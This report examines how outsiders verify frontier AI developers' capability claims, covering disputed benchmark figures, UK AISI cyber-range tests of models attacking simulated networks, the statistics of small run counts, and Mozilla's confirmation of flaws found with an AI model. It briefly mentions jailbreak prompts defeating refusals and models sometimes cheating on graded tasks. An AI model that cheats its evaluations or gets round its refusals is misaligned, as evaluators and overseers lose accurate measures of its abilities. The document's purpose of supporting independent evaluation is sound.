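# Independent evaluation of frontier AI capabilities: who can be trusted to verify developers' claims

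## Why is a developer's own account of its model not enough?

In independent evaluation of frontier AI, people outside the companies that develop frontier models test those models and check what the companies claim about them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best, so the group keeps changing. When developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta launch these models, they usually publish an announcement and a system card, a longer technical document with test results. Both contain capability claims, which are statements about what the model can do, such as solve a certain share of a set of mathematics problems or break into a computer network unaided.

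An evaluation measures some property of a model, often with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Verification is narrower and checks whether a particular statement is true. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more broadly, to mean verifying a developer's claims and also assessing its systems and practices against a standard, using non-public information. A third party is anyone outside the developer who does this work. It may be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a nonprofit such as METR, or a commercial testing firm.

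Developers accept in principle that their own accounts are not enough. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessment as a protection against blind spots and self-confirmation. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts checking company claims first among the benefits of outside evaluators.

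Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 shows why such checking matters. The company decided not to release the model generally. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme in which eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Almost nobody else could try the model. Two weeks later, Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) described a continuing debate over whether the model marked a new era of hacking or Anthropic was building hype for a fairly normal step.

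### What the developer knows and others do not

A developer knows far more about its model than any customer or regulator. Its staff see failed runs as well as good ones, and they can use versions without safeguards, the refusals and filters that limit what ordinary users can get a model to do. Anthropic's staff had worked with an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it. Outsiders typically see only a score, and Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. Even basic facts can be missing. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card omitted the number of items in OpenAI's internal test for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents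 as fact (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*).

More disclosure would narrow this gap but not close it. Some evidence is dangerous to publish. For example, a full account of an unrepaired software flaw would show attackers how to exploit it. Other evidence is commercially valuable, such as the research advances behind a new model. And much of what a company could publish would mean little to readers without the expertise to interpret it. Mainly for these reasons, Brundage and colleagues argue for auditors who are allowed to examine confidential material and report conclusions that others can rely on.

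They also argue that competition rewards marketing over safety when buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one. The careful developer pays for its precautions, while the careless one spends less and makes similar claims.

### Incentives in both directions

The knowledge gap matters more because developers have a stake in what people believe. High benchmark scores help a company win customers and hire engineers, and Forlini noted that OpenAI might list on the stock market in 2027. She reported that when OpenAI launched Astra, it first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, changed it to 2% within hours, and restored the original figure by the next day. Some of the other revisions favoured Astra and some favoured Anthropic's models. OpenAI answered that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. That may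 well be true, but outside readers could not tell whether OpenAI was correcting a figure or choosing a more flattering run.

Developers also have a reason to understate capabilities. Under their own policies, certain capabilities call for stronger and costlier safeguards, so it is convenient for them to find that a model falls just short. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to compress two years of progress into one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the model to be below this threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The company's own measurements showed capabilities improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where analysts placed the break in the trend. Staff estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold. Anthropic argued that computing power also limits research,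 so overall progress had less than doubled, and that human researchers had made the advances behind the faster improvement. It based the second claim on interviews with those researchers, which it described as the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly", though it gave external reviewers more detail.

Nothing here suggests that Anthropic slanted its judgement, and the company volunteered that its evidence was weak. It also disclosed that, late in its testing, it had found oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model. A developer can misjudge its own model without any motive to do so. But the company also writes the threshold, interprets it and decides whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic acknowledged that its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, "significant help" to expert-backed teams, already covered Mythos Preview and many other models if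 read literally. It applied a narrower reading, which the model did not meet, and said it would probably revise the wording.

So the same launch contained a very high estimate of one ability and reassuring estimates of others. The decision to withhold the model is hard to interpret from motive alone. Turning away customers costs the developer money, which makes its warning somewhat more credible, but the warning also advertised a product that rivals apparently lacked.

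### Four claims about one model

The case for withholding Mythos Preview rests on four separate claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the next.

The claim that the model finds real flaws is the easiest to check, because a program's maintainers can reproduce a fault and repair it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. Maintainers have since fixed it. But at launch, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities still awaited repair, and Anthropic could not responsibly give their details. For some, it published a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. Anyone who later receives the document can recompute the hash to confirm that it hasn't been altered. This proves that Anthropic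 held the document in April, but not that the document describes a serious flaw.

Anthropic's claim about the severity of the "thousands" was partly an extrapolation. Its contractors reviewed 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Those 198 may not represent the rest, because Anthropic sends the most severe findings to human reviewers first. An outsider would want a full count of the reports, including the rejected ones, with the maintainers' verdicts.

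**Mythos Preview can exploit software flaws.** An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw, and many real flaws never yield one. The model found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, that Carlini and colleagues thought would be hard to exploit. It also failed to build a working exploit for a flaw in software that isolates cloud customers from one another. But they report that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits from known flaws in the Firefox browser, while Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts.

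The target in that test was Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines an attacker who gets in. Nearly every success relied on the same two bugs, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, its new model still did better than its older ones. Carlini and colleagues also reported an exploit that chained four flaws and escaped a browser's sandbox, but they didn't name the browser. To establish this claim for software as people use it, an independent evaluator would have to run such attacks against complete, up-to-date systems with their defenses in place.

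**It does so better than other models.** Checking this claim requires an outsider to compare models on the same tasks, with the same tools and computing budget. Anthropic's headline comparisons were with its own products. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. These scores support a claim of progress at Anthropic, but they don't show how far ahead of the industry the company was. On the day of the announcement, Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that, according to an unnamed source, OpenAI was finishing a similar model. UK AISI soon made an outside comparison and found the model stronger than its predecessors but unable to attack hardened networks reliably, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

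No test can settle whether Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release. Evaluators can test parts of the case for caution, but the decision is a matter of policy that depends on the world as well as the model. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained that the model's skill at building complete attacks had concerned Anthropic more than its skill at finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues added that company engineers without security training had asked for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. Both points are relevant, but the conclusion also depends on how quickly maintainers can repair their software, how well safeguards would hold, and how soon a rival would offer the same ability to everyone. Anthropic's own scaling policy did not require it to withhold the model. Six months later, the company was offering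 its most capable models, including a successor to Mythos Preview, to security professionals who qualified for one of three tiers of access.

### When outsiders measured something else

Two episodes from 2025 show how a developer's figure and an outsider's can part company without anyone inventing a number.

In December 2024 OpenAI presented its o3 model and said it could answer more than 25% of the questions on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI had built with OpenAI's funding. Other models managed less than 2%. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI ran its own test and obtained roughly 10%, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3*. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had attributed the high score to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning much more computing while the model worked on its answers, and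 OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December that matched Epoch AI's result, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. A member of OpenAI's staff, quoted in Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, said the company had tuned the released version for cost and general usefulness. Epoch AI had also used an updated set of problems. The 25% score was probably accurate, but it came from a system that customers could not buy.

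LMArena is a website where visitors compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the one they prefer. The votes produce a rating like a chess player's. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, 2025). Meta had released a different version. The experimental one gave longer answers, with heavier formatting and frequent emoticons (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, tuned to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). When LMArena ranked the public version, it came 32nd, according to Techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

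In Meta's defence, heise online noted in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* that LMArena's rules did not forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. But Meta had not told readers that the result did not apply to the model they could download. Meta denied inflating its scores, though Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, Forlini reported.

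At the top of its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI gave the model's score as 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize, the outside nonprofit behind the test, published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It confirmed the 99.9% for software that used OpenAI's own features for carrying reasoning forward from one step to the next, but Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize gives every model. Both measurements are reasonable, and a reader needs both to know what the model can do alone and what it can do with its maker's tools.

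### The case against outside checks

Some people doubt that outsiders can evaluate frontier models, because much of the relevant expertise and computing power is inside the companies. To find out how dangerous its freely downloadable gpt-oss models could become if misused, OpenAI retrained them for harmful tasks itself. It argued that few organisations outside the major laboratories could have run such an experiment, and asked outside experts to review its methods and results instead. They recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some and gave reasons for rejecting others. This partly answers the objection, since reviewers can find weaknesses in an experiment they couldn't repeat, but they depend on what the company chooses to share. Outsiders have also found problems when they could run their own tests. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that UK AISI and CAISI identified and developers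 corrected before release.

A more practical worry is that each additional person with access to an unreleased model, or to the details of its training, increases the risk of a leak. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already give financial auditors access to their accounts and hired security testers access to their networks. They suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as letting a few members of an audit team read sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, and developers will probably still restrict the most sensitive material to very few people.

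The strongest objection is that a weak check may be worse than none, because it lends an outsider's name to a claim that nobody has properly examined. Outsiders also make mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, as it disclosed in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so the independent benchmark in the o3 dispute had been faulty. Brundage and colleagues, who also worry about box-ticking, propose that auditors grade each audit on a four-level scale of assurance and withdraw their conclusions once the system has changed too much for them to still apply. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, an honest evaluator has to say how little a good result proves, as UK AISI did early on when it wrote that the science was too young for its tests to certify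 any system as safe.

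## How do outsiders test what a model can do?

External capability tests follow much the same steps whatever their subject, and the choices made along the way all affect the score. The evaluator and the developer agree on a question, and the developer supplies a version of the model, with or without its safeguards. The evaluator chooses tasks, decides what tools and how much computing power the model may use, runs it several times and grades the results. The evaluator then compares the results with those of older models and states what the test could not show.

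UK AISI's tests of hacking ability are a good example because the institute has run them since 2023 and publishes many of the test settings along with the scores. It reported on Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, a newer version of that model in May, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in December.

### The question and the model

"Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test, so evaluators need a more specific question. According to UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose of the December round was to find out whether a model could, by itself, find and carry out an attack on a carefully designed company network in which nobody had deliberately left a way in. As Zorz (2026) pointed out in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, UK AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Measuring that would require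 a different experiment with human participants.

Outside testers often take their question from the developer's own policy. Under OpenAI's policy, as it stood before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber capability if it can build working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, announced that Astra had reached this level, so outside tests of the model bear on a specific claim.

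The evaluator also needs to know which version of the model it has. Developers keep training a model while outsiders test it, and save successive versions called checkpoints. Some weeks after its April report, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and got stronger results from it. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic had supplied this newer checkpoint to its partners. Anyone relying on the April results would have underestimated the model those partners were using. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November using a version that OpenAI had not yet released to the public. Results from a pre-release version apply to the released product only if the developer changes little before release.

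A test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user could obtain, while a test with them off measures what the model is able to do, which matters if someone steals the model or finds a way around its refusals. UK AISI tested the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off and warned that the results did not describe public use. OpenAI's own figures give some idea of the difference. It reported that in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attacker can try again after a refusal, but OpenAI also monitors accounts, so refusals are not its only protection.

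### Choosing tasks that are hard enough

UK AISI's simpler tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a small target system and retrieve hidden data. They range from non-expert to expert level. No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each challenge tests a skill in isolation, but a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many machines.

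The institute builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test such combinations. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

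Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. UK AISI explained that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections of the network, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Both ranges were easier to attack than many real networks because they had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once an attacker had gained access. The institute drew no conclusion about whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because neither range resembled one.

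By May the tests were becoming too easy. The newer Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in UK AISI's set of smaller exercises on every attempt, even with a tight limit on computing. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models all score near the maximum, so it can no longer distinguish between them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reached a similar conclusion from separate experiments and recommended that evaluators add active defenders to their test environments.

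UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The range represents the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research divisions and many recommended protections. The designers of earlier ranges built in a weak path for the model to find, so they knew a solution existed. Zero Energy has no deliberate weak path, which makes a success more informative but a failure harder to interpret, because the network might have had no way in.

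GPT-6.2 Astra broke into UK AISI's range in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote in a post that Constantin quoted, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

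### Tools and computing budget

A model does better with more time to work, so an evaluator has to decide when to stop it. Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In April, UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges. Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 attempts, but it was still improving when it reached the limit, so that result was not the most it could achieve.

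The institute had already studied this effect with Irregular, a security firm that also tests frontier models. Each ran some of its private tests with much larger budgets than usual, 50 million tokens at UK AISI and 1,000 turns (rounds of action) at Irregular. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so on hard tasks each further gain took about twice as much of the budget as the last. In an illustration from UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens reaches 30% at 50 million. A difference of that size could change a decision about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold.

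Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones, so a low limit most understates the abilities of newer models, which evaluators most need to understand.

UK AISI sometimes deliberately sets a low limit on the tokens a model can use. To track progress over the years, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, because recent models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a trend. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do.

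The software around the model also matters. A scaffold, or harness, connects the model to its tools and keeps it working toward the goal. When the consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models on hacking ability, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13. After the firm gave it a specialised attack harness, it rivalled Anthropic's Mythos, which had scored 80, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Elicitation is evaluators' term for the prompts, tools and computing budget they use to try to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. UK AISI used a simple scaffold for its small exercises, and said of Zero Energy that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model might all have improved the results.

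### How much can ten runs prove?

Models generate their output partly at random, so the same model may break into a network on one attempt and fail on the next. Evaluators therefore repeat the test, but they rarely do more than about a dozen long runs because each takes time and money.

Suppose a model has a fixed probability *p* of finishing a range and its attempts are independent. The best estimate of *p* from 3 successes in 10 attempts is 30%, but other values would also produce that result fairly often. A standard method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, sets limits on the plausible values of *p*. The lower limit is the value at which 3 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the value at which 3 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 3 in 10, the limits are about 7% and 65%, so the April result is consistent with a model that succeeds once in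 fifteen attempts and with one that succeeds in nearly two out of three.

When every attempt succeeds, the upper limit is 100%. If the chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 12 successes in a row is *p*¹². The lower limit is the value of *p* that makes *p*¹² equal to 0.025, which is about 0.74. So GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy is good evidence of a success rate above roughly 74% under those conditions, but it does not prove that the model would always succeed.

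| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
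| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint was plausibly stronger than the older one, but their completion counts on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower do not establish this on their own. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones twice as often. If the two were equally able, chance alone would divide their nine successes in twenty attempts at least that unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower three times, while the older one never did. This is further evidence of improvement, though three completions are not many.

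How evaluators count interrupted runs can also affect the results. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt on Zero Energy, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). UK AISI reported results for completed runs, which is reasonable if the model didn't cause the fault. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would reduce the lower limit on the model's success rate from 72% to about 62%.

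More runs would narrow these intervals. An evaluator would need about 80 attempts to measure a success rate of around 30% to within ten percentage points either way. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 per attempt on Zero Energy, testing one model on one range would cost about $34,000 in model usage. The intervals also account only for chance variation between runs, so even 80 runs on one simulated network would reveal little about how the model would perform on another.

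### Grading and comparison

Grading Zero Energy takes little judgement. The model had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems and prove this by producing a specific secret. Someone still has to read the record of the run to see how the model got the secret, since models sometimes cheat.

Pass-or-fail grading discards information when a model completes most of a task but fails, so UK AISI also counts completed steps on The Last Ones. Irregular has developed a method for scoring whole operations, described in *Introducing SOLVE+*, because scores for single tasks do not capture the difficulty of a long attack.

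Evaluators also differ in how they combine repeated attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded at least once on 9 of 10 long attack scenarios, but that its average success rate was 59%. The chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That chance is the relevant measure for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but the average is more relevant if a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

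Press reports may highlight a model's best run. The headline on Constantin's article gave GPT-6.2 Astra's time for Zero Energy as five hours, which was its fastest run and cost about $50. The body of the article gave the medians of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra's median time was 42.6 hours.

A model's score is more informative when an older model has been tested in the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol was the control on Zero Energy, and its failures make luck a poor explanation for the newer models' success. Even three failures by Sol against twelve successes by GPT-6.2 Astra would be a split expected by chance only once in 455 times if the two models were equally able.

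For longer comparisons, UK AISI uses time horizons. The institute estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its smaller exercises, and has timed experts on more than a third of them. A model's horizon is the length of task at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the 2.5-million-token limit, it was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded both trends, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

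The 4.7-month estimate does not depend heavily on any single model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one was left out. METR's measurements of software engineering, a related skill, implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. But UK AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Because the newest models solved nearly all of them, the institute could no longer estimate those models' time horizons with any precision.

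Comparisons also depend on what the evaluator holds constant. The security firm XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and called Mythos Preview's precision for a given number of tokens unprecedented. But the model was no longer the best in XBOW's tests once the firm accounted for estimated running costs. The Decoder reported that a system based on GPT-5.5, when given more time, often did as well or better for less money.

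### What the December result leaves open

UK AISI listed many limits to its Zero Energy result, and several, though not all, made the attack easier. The network's machines had automated protection, but no security staff or AI system was responding to the intrusion. The institute had switched off one of Windows' security features because it worked badly with the simulation. The systems' security updates also dated from before September 2026.

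The test's most awkward limitation came from a setup error. According to Zorz, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so they began with more access than UK AISI had intended. If Sol had the same advantage, the error doesn't explain why the newer models succeeded and Sol failed. But we can't tell from the test how often the newer models would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

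Other features may have made the attack harder than usual. Real users and the outdated equipment that accumulates in an ordinary company can give an attacker an opening, and Zero Energy had neither. It was also small and kept everything on the company's own premises, while most organisations now rely partly on cloud services. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can find a route through a well-designed network by themselves, but much weaker evidence about any particular company. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April and says the institute expects to test other developers' models later.

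### A second evaluator

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately, with different tasks. Its main test, FrontierCyber, uses real, current software and hardware instead of a simulated company. Each of the 226 challenges sets a security goal that the firm can verify, and none contains a planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, or 38%, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15%. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty.

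| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | none | none |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and Sol did worse on the easy ones than on either. The predicted difficulty evidently did not match how difficult the challenges were for these models. Neither model succeeded at the elite level, so some targets were beyond them, but the four levels are not a steady scale of difficulty.

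While attempting these challenges, GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system that let an attacker run code on the server. In a set of shorter exercises, it did better than Sol at attacking networks and exploiting flaws, but about the same at evasion (avoiding security defences), where it scored 52% and Sol scored 51%. The evasion score matters for interpreting Zero Energy because nobody there was watching for an intruder.

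UK AISI and Irregular both found that GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. They tested the two models on different tasks, so a fault in UK AISI's router could not have affected Irregular's scores. Results went from no successes to complete success on the cyber range, but only from 15% to 38% on the separate challenges, partly because of how the tests are designed. A cyber range requires a long chain of successes. If an attack took 20 steps and a model had an 80% chance of completing each one, it would finish about 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish about 82% of the time. A moderate gain in reliability can therefore turn near-certain failure into frequent success on a range, while scores on separate challenges rise more gradually.

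OpenAI supplied the models to both evaluators, who had also worked together on methods, so their agreement could partly reflect shared errors. SpecterOps (2026) also announced in November that it had joined OpenAI's partner network, which gives it a commercial link to the company. Irregular's article gives no token or turn limit for its scores, although Irregular's study with UK AISI had recommended publishing such limits. The article covers only GPT-6 Astra, so it is not evidence for or against UK AISI's figures for GPT-6.2.

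UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra broke into a hardened network every time, while Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". These findings can both be right, because a network may have weaknesses in how its parts fit together even when each product is well protected, and Zero Energy lacked some defences that a fully hardened target would have.

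This difference matters for OpenAI's claim that the model is "Critical". UK AISI said its results supported that rating, and they fit the part of the definition about carrying out a new attack from start to finish, though on only one simulated network. Irregular's discoveries are more relevant to the other part, which requires working exploits in many hardened real-world systems. The evidence for that part is weaker because, although the model found serious flaws in real products, Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for one of them, and the model did not compromise any fully hardened target.

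## What do flaws found in real software prove about a model?

The designers of a cyber range decide how hard it is to break into, but programmers introduced the flaws in real software by accident, sometimes decades ago. The software's maintainers, who do not work for the AI developer, judge reports of these flaws. Two projects have published detailed records of searches of their code with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. One release of Mozilla's Firefox browser included fixes for 271 flaws found with the model. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data over networks, confirmed one flaw from the model's first search.

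### How a maintainer confirms a flaw

In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, describes how the project handles reports of security flaws. A reporter sends a private description of the suspected problem. Members of the security team, which then had seven experienced maintainers, study the claim, question the reporter and run any code that is supposed to trigger the fault. They reject most reports at this stage, either because nothing is wrong or because the fault is an ordinary bug that an attacker could not usefully exploit.

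If the team confirms the flaw, it works with the reporter to determine what an attacker would need and what damage could follow, then rates the flaw low, medium, high or critical. A maintainer writes a fix. The team identifies which versions contain the flaw and which change introduced it, writes an advisory and assigns a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. It publishes the details together with the release that contains the fix.

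A false claim has little chance of surviving this process. A maintainer can run the reporter's code to see whether the program misbehaves, and has to locate the mistake to repair it. After publication, anyone can repeat the demonstration on an old version and check that it fails on the new one. Maintainers have little reason to accept doubtful reports, since each confirmed flaw brings them more work. They can't easily dismiss a genuine vulnerability, because the CVE programme has an appeals process and, as Stenberg notes, somebody else will assign the CVE number if curl refuses.

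A confirmed report is very strong evidence that a flaw exists. It is weaker evidence of how much the flaw matters, because projects use different severity scales and differ on which bugs count as vulnerabilities. It is weaker still as evidence about a model, because maintainers examine the mistake in their code and usually know little about how much searching or human help it took to find it.

### Firefox: 271 flaws and three credits

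Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox. In April, Mozilla released Firefox 150 and said it fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Yet the official advisory credited only three CVEs to Claude. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* inferred that many of the 271 were probably minor or did not qualify for a public CVE.

That was a sensible guess from the advisory, but it was wrong. Mozilla explained the numbers two weeks after its announcement, in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mozilla gives each flaw reported by an outsider its own CVE, but groups the flaws its staff find into a few shared entries. Firefox 150 had three shared entries, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. These 316 bugs include some that staff found in other ways, such as fuzzing, in which a machine feeds a program many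 odd inputs until something breaks.

Mozilla's staff ran Mythos Preview themselves, so the 271 flaws went into the shared entries. The three CVEs credited to Claude were for separate flaws that Anthropic's researchers had reported a couple of months earlier, so the gap between 271 and three doesn't indicate severity.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A victim can trigger a high-rated flaw through normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, but would have to take unusual and complex steps to trigger a moderate one. Mozilla reserves its critical rating for flaws that are already public or that attackers are known to be using, so the absence of critical ratings doesn't show that the flaws were minor.

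Mozilla gives a flaw a high rating based on the symptoms of a crash, such as a program using memory it has already freed, and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit the flaw. It generally doesn't build exploits to check, so a high rating does not mean that anyone has built a working attack. In most cases, a single high-rated flaw would not let an attacker take over Firefox, because the attacker would still be confined to the browser's sandbox.

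Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for months after a repair, but it released 12 early so that others could judge the work. They describe bugs that include one 15 years old and another 20 years old. Several describe ways out of the sandbox, for which the model was allowed to assume that an attacker already controlled the process inside it. Mozilla chose the 12 itself, in a way it called somewhat arbitrary. The record is good evidence for Anthropic's claim that the model finds real and serious flaws, but much weaker evidence for the separate claim about turning flaws into attacks.

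### How Mozilla filtered out false reports

Mozilla had previously asked older models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to review risky code for vulnerabilities, but got too many false reports for the method to be practical on a large scale. An engineer can need hours to refute a plausible but mistaken report that a model generates in seconds.

Mozilla's new harness requires the model to demonstrate any bug it reports. The basic prompt says that a certain part of the code contains a bug and asks the model to find it and build a test case, which the model then runs against Firefox. If the browser fails in a way that an automatic memory checker recognises, the report goes forward. If the model cannot reproduce the bug, the harness discards the report. Mozilla ran many copies in parallel, each assigned to one file. Engineers then removed duplicates, assessed the remaining reports and wrote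 fixes, with more than 100 people contributing code.

This filter works best on memory errors, because a machine can detect them. It helps less with logic errors, such as sending a cookie to the wrong website, because the program runs normally and only someone who knows the rules can tell that it did the wrong thing. Mozilla also didn't say how many candidates its harness or engineers rejected, so outsiders can't calculate how often the model was wrong.

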